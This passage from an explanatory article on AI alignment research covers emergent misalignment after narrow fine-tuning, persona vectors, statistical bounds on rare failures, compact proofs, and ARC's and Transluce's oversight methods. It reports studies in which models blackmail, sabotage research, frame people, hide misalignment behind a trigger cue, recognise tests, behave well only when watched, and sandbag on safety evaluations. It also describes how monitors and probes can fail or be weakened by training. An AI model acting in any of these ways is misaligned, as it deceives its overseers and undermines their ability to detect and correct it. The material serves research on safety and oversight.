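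McKenzie and colleagues point out that this ability to resist steering could protect an AI model from an attacker but could also weaken a developer's control. However, they tested only steering that was irrelevant to the question, so the results don't show that a model would resist steering towards honesty, for example. A developer who relies on steering can check that it still works by measuring behaviour over whole answers, because a feature may stay at its target level in the steered layer while the text drifts back to unsteered behaviour.

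### Narrow training with broad effects

Steering stops when developers switch it off, but training changes the model's weights. Fine-tuning is a short round of further training on a particular dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code that came with no warning to the user. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as they expected, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

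*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the requests explained that the insecure code was for teaching. The insecure code alone was therefore not the cause. The effect seems to depend on what kind of assistant would answer that request with that code.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reported the same result with bad advice in eight subjects. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found mixed results in open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. Of these, the ones that were better aligned at the start tended to worsen more.

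Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. They ran the same test prompts through the model before and after, picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and steered with each one. Ten features had the most control over misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it caused misalignment, and steering the fine-tuned versions away from it suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm.

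They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. Shifting towards a character who gives bad advice would then be an easy way to fit a dataset of bad advice, and the character's other habits would come with it. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes supporting evidence from another group, which found that shifting a persona reduces training error faster than learning the narrow habit alone.

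The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, but misalignment didn't show up in the tests until the share of bad data was somewhere between 25% and 75%.

Further training can hide misalignment without removing it. Wang and colleagues trained the misaligned GPT-4o on only about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. But in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained AI models on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation. These models passed the standard tests, yet could still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the original coding data.

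In a related experiment they mixed the two kinds of data. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when asked to answer in the form of a Python string. Some misalignment of this kind remained even with 5% insecure code. This fits well with the rise in the toxic persona feature at 5%, although the two teams worked with different fine-tuned models. The feature may have reflected existing misalignment that the test prompts did not trigger.

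### Predicting a change of character

A persona vector is a direction that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice or a tendency to flatter. Researchers usually find one by taking a difference of averages, as they do for steering. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) compare replies written under instructions that bring out the trait with replies written under instructions that suppress it. They use only replies that another AI model judges to be coherent and to clearly follow the instructions.

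Developers can then measure how far a round of training moves an AI model along the vector. Suppose the vector is (0.6, 0, 0.8), as in the first toy case. If the average activations on a fixed set of prompts are (1, 1, 0.5) before training and (1.5, 1, 1.5) afterwards, the reading rises from 1.0 to 2.1. Developers might see this shift before the model gives a bad answer. *Where is the Mind?* reports that persona vectors predicted and controlled the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning. Developers can also use the vectors to filter out training examples that would move a model in an unwanted direction.

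Behaviour alone can also support a prediction. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five AI models to give unsafe answers in one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe answers in others, such as DIY. They converted each rate to a probit, which is its position on a normal bell curve. A rate of 50% has a probit of 0, and 84% has a probit of about 1. The results then lay close to a straight line:

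probit of rate elsewhere ≈ a + b × probit of rate in the trained subject.

If a is −0.5 and b is 0.6, an AI model that gives unsafe answers to half of the medical questions should do so for about 31% of the DIY questions. If it gives unsafe answers to 84% of the medical questions, the prediction for DIY is 54%.

For a given pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted AI models of different sizes and from different developers. Predictions were less reliable for an AI model left out of the fit. The median R², where 1 is a perfect prediction, was 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for flattery.

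Common training settings, such as the learning rate, had little effect on the slope b. They reduced the spread mainly because the AI model learned less of the trained behaviour. The choice of which layers to train made more difference. For spread from medicine to DIY, the slope was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. For flattery, the choice of layers hardly mattered. Restricting training to certain layers may therefore limit some side effects, but developers can't assume it will limit all of them.

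### Training that carries over and training that doesn't

Good behaviour can also generalise beyond the training data, though not always from the data one would expect. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases.

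Training the model first on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI refuses the temptation lowered the rate only to 15%. When the training replies also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a dataset nearly three times as large lowered it to about 1%. But this training did not reduce misalignment in separate, broader audits.

In a very different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this data matched the best test result, which had taken about 85 million tokens, and the model also did better on the broader assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have) and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits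 of this kind of training also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training so close to a test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

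The researchers conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour works better than demonstrating the behaviour alone, but they don't fully understand why. Their experiments mostly used small and mid-sized Claude models. Other research that Anthropic published the same week found that two AI models with identical alignment fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on documents they had trained on earlier. To predict a dataset's effect, a developer therefore also has to know something about the model being trained on it.

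### What a list drawn up beforehand would have missed

A developer who listed the safety-relevant features of GPT-4o before fine-tuning it on code might well have included insecure code and deception, but probably not sarcasm in fiction. That feature turned out to be one of the ten with the most control over misalignment.

Anthropic's experience with Claude 4 supports the same conclusion. Most of the safety training for that family of models consisted of conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this left a gap, and that when Claude had tools in the dilemmas, it behaved like the AIs in stories it had read during pretraining. Adding descriptions of tools to the safety training reduced misalignment, even though the tasks never required the tools. Few people would have listed the mere presence of tools as relevant to blackmail.

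A short, fixed list would therefore have missed much of what mattered. A large dictionary, combined with a comparison before and after training, has a better chance of catching it. The toxic persona feature was already in the autoencoder's dictionary, which was built from general text and not from the fine-tuned versions. Wang and colleagues also repeated the first step of their search using only the fine-tuning data, without any tests for misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three features for sarcasm were still among the 100 whose activation had risen most, and a person can read 100 labels in an afternoon.

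This was an easy case, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They knew what the bad behaviour was and could easily reproduce it, and the fine-tuning was brief. Longer training might change the network so much that the old dictionary no longer describes it. A comparison could also miss a feature that activates only on a particular cue, such as a request for a Python string, if no prompt contains that cue.

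### When a successor arrives

A new version of a model may differ from the old one in far more ways than a fine-tuned copy does. Barez and colleagues warn in their survey that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as the models grow.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of trouble. The text already seems to be getting less informative. The best evidence from 2026 that models write down less of their relevant reasoning comes from studying whether they recognise tests. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, mentioned tests less often than earlier models but was better at recognising them. The declining value of written reasoning was also one reason Anthropic changed its priorities in December. These findings don't measure how much reasoning in general goes unwritten, but they make internal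 probes more important. Training an AI model against any monitor, whether it reads text or activations, can make that monitor less informative.

Little direct evidence shows how well probes transfer from one version of a model to the next. The closest evidence comes from persona vectors. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits, including malice and flattery, at many points during the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open AI model. The vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and even the early ones could steer the finished chat model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that when researchers cannot extract a vector from an AI model itself, a vector from a related fine-tuned variant can work. It leaves open whether its map of traits carries over to other AI models or survives fine-tuning.

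However, successful steering doesn't guarantee that an old probe will still read correctly. The earliest OLMo vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. At that cosine, a push of 5 along the old direction moves the feature by 1.5, which may be enough to change behaviour. But a probe that uses the old direction with a threshold of 1.5 would miss a feature with a strength of 2, because it would read as only 0.6. Something unrelated with the same strength could read as high as 1.9 and set off a false alarm.

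The OLMo vectors changed much less between neighbouring points in training, so a probe might still work after a modest update. It won't work on a successor trained from scratch, because the numbers inside two separately trained networks have no common order or meaning, and one network may have more of them than the other. The developer can reuse the labelled examples used to build the old probe, but has to find the direction again in the new model.

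### Measuring again after every change

Control engineers who fitted design models in rounds collected new data under each new controller. Similarly, AI developers can repeat the relevant measurements after every change. When they steer a model, this means testing it with the steering on. After fine-tuning, they can run the same prompts through both versions and compare the features, and add tests that resemble the new training data. For a successor model, they have to refit and revalidate every probe.

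Refitting a probe takes little work, because the developer only has to run the old examples through the new network. Validating it takes more work. In the earlier example, showing that a probe's false alarm rate was low enough took about 32,000 harmless cases. A developer with 20 such probes and five new versions a year would need 3.2 million probe readings annually, although one run of the network could supply readings for all 20 probes.

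Computers can do some of the checking when a new model replaces an old one, but people's time is probably scarcer than computing power. People have to write realistic new tests, since the new model may recognise the old ones, and investigate results that don't make sense. Apollo Research, for example, had a few days with Claude Opus 4.6, which was not enough for a formal assessment.

Re-measurement also has to keep pace with new versions of the model. If a full check takes three weeks and a new version arrives every eight, the developer can keep up by holding back each release until its check is done. If new versions arrive every two weeks, the checks fall further behind with each one unless the developer skips versions or runs checks in parallel. A model can change much faster within a single training run. Training on secure code repaired GPT-4o's visible misalignment in only 35 steps, so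 a model's apparent character can change between two checks that seem close together.

Engineers avoided this problem by keeping each controller fixed while they collected data, and often by limiting how much the next controller could differ from it. AI developers can likewise freeze a model's weights during each check and make smaller changes between checks. Safeguards that update themselves continuously would save time, but Rohrs's adaptive controllers, which also updated continuously, drifted into instability because the data they learned from contained too little information.

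Even a prompt and careful check works only if someone can recognise bad behaviour. Jan Leike of Anthropic says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because current AI models aren't really superhuman. If a successor model's work is too difficult for people to judge, they will struggle to label the examples that a new probe needs.

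## Bounding the risk from what is not understood

Control engineers can leave a lot out of a design model if they can bound the effect of what is missing, as in the small-gain test. The equivalent for an AI model would be a well-supported bound, such as "at most one catastrophic action in a billion uses".

AI developers don't have such a figure yet. In aviation and nuclear power, companies write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI models, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

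### What testing alone can bound

The simplest way to bound a failure rate is to run tests and count the failures. Suppose an AI model fails with probability p on each use. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

This is the source of the earlier 3/n limit, which statisticians call the rule of three. (The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.) A million tests without a failure leave an upper bound of about 3 in a million on the failure rate, so a service that handles a billion requests could still have up to 3,000 failures. To lower the bound to one in a billion, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure.

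The tests also have to be independent. If a million tests consist of 1,000 scenarios with 1,000 small variations each, and the variations of a scenario nearly always pass or fail together, the developer has about 1,000 independent tests. The bound is then closer to 3 in 1,000.

It matters even more that the tests resemble actual use. Suppose 1% of uses after release are of a kind the tests never included. The tests put no limit on the failure rate for those uses, so the bound for all uses rises from 0.0003% to just over 1%, which would allow 10 million failures in a billion uses.

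Tests and real use can differ in length. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI concluded that the most useful evaluations match real use in both the duration and the content of the work. If each step of a task has a 3 in a million chance of failure, a 1,000-step task has about a 3 in 1,000 chance of failure. Later steps may also be riskier than earlier ones, which a test of single replies wouldn't show.

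OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides the company's methods into three kinds. Static evaluations are fixed sets of tests that measure known risks. Monitoring tracks behaviour during training and deployment. Adversarial audits deliberately stress-test alignment. OpenAI accepts that each method has limitations. For static evaluations, it discusses whether the results hold outside the test and whether AI models recognise that they are being tested.

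OpenAI had measured some of these limits in June, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Its researchers took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old AI model's last reply and had a new model write a replacement. They then counted how often 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour occurred and compared the rates with those after release. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, though the largest errors could be roughly ten times greater.

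These tests closely resemble real use. When asked to tell tests from real traffic, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of those in some traditional evaluations. But the method can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and even that rate would mean 5,000 cases in a billion messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a run of a million.

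The simulation also replays what people asked the previous model, and they may ask a more capable model for different things. OpenAI recommends adversarial tests and targeted analysis for rare failures. These may find such a failure, but they don't give a failure rate, because the testers choose the hardest cases.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes a six-week pilot in which the research organisation's staff work inside OpenAI and assess how well the company's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. This could improve the evaluations, but the rule of three would still apply to them.

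Partial understanding could help developers choose what to test. Suppose they knew that a catastrophic failure can happen only when a certain feature is active, and that the feature is active in one use in 1,000. They could then run all million tests on inputs that activate it. If none failed, the bound would be 3 in a million for those uses and 3 in a billion for all uses, a thousand times lower than before. But if the failure also happens without the feature in one use in a million, the true rate is several hundred times higher than the bound. The bound therefore depends on a claim about the parts of the network that the developers have not examined.

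### What the known features leave out

A sparse autoencoder at least makes it possible to measure how much it misses. Subtracting its reconstruction of an activation vector from the original gives the remainder:

activations = known features + remainder.

Researchers usually report the average squared length of the remainder as a share of the activations' variance. For the natural language autoencoders described earlier, that share was 20% to 40%.

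Researchers don't all calculate this share in the same way. Some divide the average squared remainder by the average squared distance from the mean, while others calculate the share for each vector and then average the shares. Suppose two vectors have squared distances from the mean of 1 and 99, and squared remainders of 0.5 and 9.5. The first method gives 10/100, or 10%. The second averages 50% and 9.6%, which gives about 30%. A figure for unexplained variance therefore means little unless the researchers give the formula.

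The share can also improve while the autoencoder gets worse. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a February 2026 post, reports that in middle layers explained variance could rise with scale while the AI model's behaviour was preserved less well. The variance of the activations grows with scale, so the same remainder is a smaller share of it. If the variance grows from 10 to 100 and the squared remainder from 2 to 10, the unexplained share falls from 20% to 10% even though the squared remainder is five times larger.

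The post recommends measuring behaviour instead. Researchers replace the activations with the autoencoder's version, run the later layers as usual, and measure how much worse the AI model predicts the next token. Claflin's *Feature Integration Spaces* similarly describes autoencoders that rebuild activations accurately but cause "pathological behavioral errors". The behavioural measure is better for most purposes, but it is an average, so a rare failure hardly affects it.

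A small remainder can do a lot of harm if it points in the wrong direction. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 and the remainder has a length of 1, so that only 1% of the variance is unexplained. Suppose also that an AI model scores each request by taking the dot product of the activations with a weight vector of length 5, and refuses if the score is above zero. If the remainder points directly against the weight vector, it lowers the score by 5. If the known features alone would give a request a score of 3, its actual score is −2, and the AI model complies.

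If the remainder points in a random direction in a space of 10,000 dimensions, it typically changes the score by only 5/√10,000, or 0.05, which is too little to matter. Whether this 1% could change the outcome therefore depends on whether the developer can treat it as random.

What sparse autoencoders leave out clearly has some structure, which is some evidence against treating it as random. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear formula could predict about half of this remainder, and more than 90% of its length. Larger autoencoders mostly failed in the same contexts as smaller ones. These results are about older autoencoders, and a predictable remainder isn't necessarily dangerous.

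Narrowing the task can greatly reduce the part of a model that is left unexplained. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes autoencoders trained only on medical text. They left so little variance unexplained that the researchers concluded an autoencoder of reasonable size could learn all the features required for one domain. The helicopter engineers similarly fitted their design model only around the frequency of the vibration. However, they could rely on the frequency staying in that range, whereas a medical assistant may get a question about something other than medicine, and its developer would need a reliable way to notice when that happens.

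### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

One way to avoid assumptions about the remainder is to suppose that it always does the worst thing possible. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on a very small problem in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

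There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so we can prove a network's accuracy by running it on every one of them, without understanding how it works. But each extra number in the input multiplies the work by 64, and the work soon becomes impossible.

The researchers knew how these networks find the answer. The attention head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next lower number, so the largest number in the input gets most of the attention. The head then copies whatever it attends to. The position of the numbers makes almost no difference.

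They used this to shorten the proof. An attention head takes a weighted average of what it reads, and they showed that if a network is right on certain simpler inputs, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the mixtures of them. The number of cases is then proportional to 64³ instead of 64⁴, and the proof needs about four million times fewer operations. However, it guarantees an accuracy of only 95.3%.

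To go below the cube, the researchers had to use everything they knew about the mechanism and bound its parts separately, which loses information about how the parts are related. Suppose one part contributes 10 to the right answer when a number is even and 0 when it is odd, and another part does the opposite. The total is always 10, but each part's minimum is 0, so separate bounds guarantee only a total of 0. The researchers recovered some of what they had lost by first taking out the average effect of the shared number, which they could do because they knew which parts hardly varied.

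| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Simpler inputs only | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Parts bounded separately, averages taken out | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Parts bounded separately, averages left in | 2 million | 34.9% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally needed more knowledge of the mechanism and gave weaker bounds. For proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be tighter on networks that more closely matched the researchers' simplified account. The bound can therefore also be used to test an explanation, because an explanation that leaves out something important gives a worse bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for this purpose.

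A guarantee of 95.3% is impressive for so little computation, but it would do little to prevent catastrophes, because it allows the network to be wrong on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs and doesn't identify which ones.

Scaling up is also difficult, because worst-case errors accumulate. The attention calculation multiplies four tables of numbers together, and each table is close to a very simple pattern. When the researchers replaced each table with its pattern and assumed that the four small errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee worthless. The errors didn't reinforce one another, but the researchers found no shorter explanation of why than multiplying out the tables, and they suspect that many networks have none.

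Later work has extended the method only modestly. *Evaluating Explanations* cites follow-up papers by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and by Jaburi and colleagues in 2025, but there appears to be no published compact proof for a language model that people use. Gross and colleagues left out feed-forward blocks, which make up a large part of any such model. One of their suggestions for future work was to replace worst-case assumptions with arguments about the typical case.

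### Estimating rare failures from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an alignment theory nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, works mainly on such arguments. Its researchers want to analyse an AI model's weights to estimate how often it will fail, without running it on samples and counting the failures.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains why this might work. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸. A developer who knew this could estimate that probability by measuring each condition separately, with about three million samples, whereas waiting for a catastrophe to appear would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

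But this estimate holds only if the three conditions are independent. If a single unusual input causes all three, the probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times greater than the estimate. A good estimator must therefore detect the connections between the parts of a network, including those created by training.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that for any type of network, there is an estimator of the average output that is at least as accurate as sampling in the same computing time. The estimator is given the network's weights and an explanation of their structure that is at most a constant factor longer than the weights. The explanation can't just contain the answer, because the estimator has to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

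The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives a working rule: never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network answers 1 on each of 100 inputs, and nothing known about its structure explains why. Sampling would give the estimate that it always answers 1, whereas a mechanistic estimator would count those 100 answers and make no assumption about the rest. This matters for an AI model that behaves well whenever there are signs that it is being watched, because the rule forbids using its past good behaviour as evidence of how it will behave unwatched.

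Matching sampling would not be enough to find very rare failures, because sampling can't find them either. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones, but neither this nor the principle itself has been proved.

### The result for random networks

In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC published *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method estimates a network's average output when the inputs follow a normal distribution. It beats sampling on wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) whose weights are random, as they are before training. MLPs are simple networks that have only feed-forward layers, without the attention blocks of a transformer.

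A single neuron shows how this can work without samples. If its input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron replaces negative numbers with zero, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

A neuron in the next layer adds up the outputs of many such neurons, each multiplied by a random weight. The total roughly follows a bell curve too, so the calculation can continue from layer to layer. But the curve isn't exactly normal, and the neurons' outputs are slightly correlated. The researchers track these departures with cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with the mean and variance and goes on to measures of how several neurons vary together. For a perfect bell curve, every cumulant after the variances and covariances is zero.

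In a wide network, the estimator becomes more accurate as it tracks more cumulants. If it tracks them up to order K, its average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/(width)ᴷ. With K = 3, doubling the width cuts the squared error to an eighth. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, their best version eventually beats sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers neurons with polynomial response functions, while the experiments used more ordinary functions.

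At a width of 256, the best versions matched the accuracy of sampling with about 1,000 times less computation in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, tracking cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the estimator often takes longer to run than sampling, since nobody has tried hard to optimise it.

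The results on rare events matter most for safety. The researchers defined an event as an output above a threshold of 3 and gave both methods about the same computation, enough for 5,695 samples. Sampling is worse than guessing zero when the event is rarer than one in 5,695. The estimator's typical error was below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, or about one in 570,000. It still did better than the alternatives until the events were as rare as about one in 57 million.

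ARC has similar results for other problems with random ingredients, such as the chance that a random point satisfies many random conditions at once. But the guarantee for MLPs applies to the average error over random weights, not to the error for each network. If the average squared error is ε², at most one network in 100 can have an error above 10ε, and the theorem doesn't show which networks those are. Robust control needs a limit that holds for the particular plant, but this estimator gives only a probability that the limit holds, and that probability is valid only if the weights are random.

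### From random networks to language models

Training makes the weights far from random, and the estimator has no guarantee for such weights. Suppose training causes 200 neurons to activate together on one input in a billion. Their means and correlations would look almost normal, so an estimator that tracks only low-order cumulants would miss the pattern. In a random network, such a coincidence is so unlikely that the estimator can safely ignore it.

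ARC proposes giving the estimator "advice" about which patterns to track. A second algorithm would update the advice during training, with each small change to the weights. The researchers compare this to a mathematical proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and updating the advice would be the inductive step, which they expect to be much harder.

The tiny trained networks in AlgZoo, mentioned earlier, show how much harder this is. For most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters, the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* states that even matching the accuracy of sampling would be a "major research breakthrough". In 2025, the center also reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the weights after that layer, but it had not fully solved the problem.

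The centre had tried trained networks before it turned to random ones. According to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that used the trained networks' internals beat simple sampling. In 2026 the centre opened a public contest for estimators that use a network's weights. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that the contest starts with random networks because trained ones are challenging even when they are tiny. The first phase closed in August (jamesrahenry, 2026, *A Technique Census of Phase 1*).

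Winer, who stresses that this is a personal view of ARC's plan, says the plan needs a way to handle real inputs as well as trained weights. The inputs in the MLP experiment followed a known formula, but nobody has a formula for what people type into ChatGPT, only a very large number of examples. The plan also needs a mathematical definition of good or bad behaviour. One option is a second AI system that classifies outputs as catastrophic or not, but a model smarter than this classifier could fool it, and the risk estimate would then be too low.

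Language models also contain attention blocks, and they reuse the same weights for every token they generate. ARC expects networks that reuse their weights to be much harder to analyze than MLPs, because complicated structure can arise in them even by chance. Its researchers don't yet have a solution for random networks of this kind, let alone trained ones.

If all of this worked, developers could train an AI model directly to lower its estimated chance of catastrophe, even if no catastrophe appeared in the training data. Wu and colleagues demonstrated a very small version of such training, using estimates instead of samples to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. It was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. Winer notes that the estimator would have to be adversarially robust, since training would otherwise favour AI models whose risk it underestimates.

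None of this would require a person to understand the network. The explanation that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has in mind could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because only the estimator would use it. ARC contrasts this with most interpretability research, which aims for a partial understanding that people can follow, and describes its own aim as "full, algorithmic understanding". This would put the estimator on the top rung of the ladder of understanding, even if no person had reached the rung below.

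People would still need a reason to trust the estimate. For the random networks, the researchers checked their estimates against about 17 billion samples per network, which is hardly possible with a large language model. Developers could check the estimator on failures common enough to count, but accuracy on one-in-1,000 failures doesn't guarantee accuracy on one-in-a-billion failures, so they would have to rely on the mathematics for the rarest ones.

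### Training an AI system to answer questions about another

Transluce has a different plan that also doesn't require people to understand the network. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, July 2026) proposes training an AI system on a very large number of experiments on another AI model, the "subject". People could then ask the trained system questions about the subject, such as whether it has an objective that it wouldn't admit to.

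Each experiment is a short Python program that can give the subject model a new prompt, steer its activations or fine-tune it, and then measure its outputs or activations. The oversight system learns to predict some of a program's results from the others. Developers can generate as much training data as their budget allows, and they can always get the right answers by running the programs.

Steinhardt gives the example of a search for sandbagging that uses a simple program. The program generates 20 tasks of a given kind, gives each one to the model being tested with and without a label identifying it as a safety evaluation, and has another AI model rate the answers from 0 to 10. If the average is more than 1.5 points lower with the label, the program reports a gap. The oversight system has to find kinds of task that produce such a gap. A person can then run the program and see the gap without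 trusting the oversight system.

A person would have to rerun the test on new tasks, because a large search also finds gaps that are due to chance. If ratings of single answers vary by about 2 points, a search through 1,000 kinds of task would turn up about nine false gaps of 1.5 points, and most of them would disappear on a second run.

A search that finds nothing is much harder to trust. The program in the example compares labelled tasks with unlabelled ones, so if the subject recognises both as tests, it may do equally badly on both and show no gap. The output would be correct, but it wouldn't answer the question the developer had in mind. Steinhardt's working hypothesis is that any well-defined question about oversight can be turned into a program of this kind, but even if that is true, someone still has to choose the right program.

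The plan would also lack some of the protection that ARC wants. The oversight system learns from experiments on the subject and applies what it has learned to untested situations. ARC's rule forbids this step because a subject with a hidden objective might behave differently in those situations. But Transluce's method can start with today's language models, whereas ARC's can't yet handle a trained network of 432 parameters.

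The plan is still untested. Steinhardt proposes to test it in stages, with larger and larger systems, and to publish updates along the way. If it succeeds, it could make audits much more informative. In the earlier example, an audit that found nothing lowered a developer's estimate of the chance of a hidden objective only from 5% to 4.4%. If an oversight system that detects 90% of such objectives found nothing, the estimate would fall from 5% to about 0.5%. However, the system's makers could measure that rate only on planted objectives, and an objective that arose by itself in training might be harder to find.
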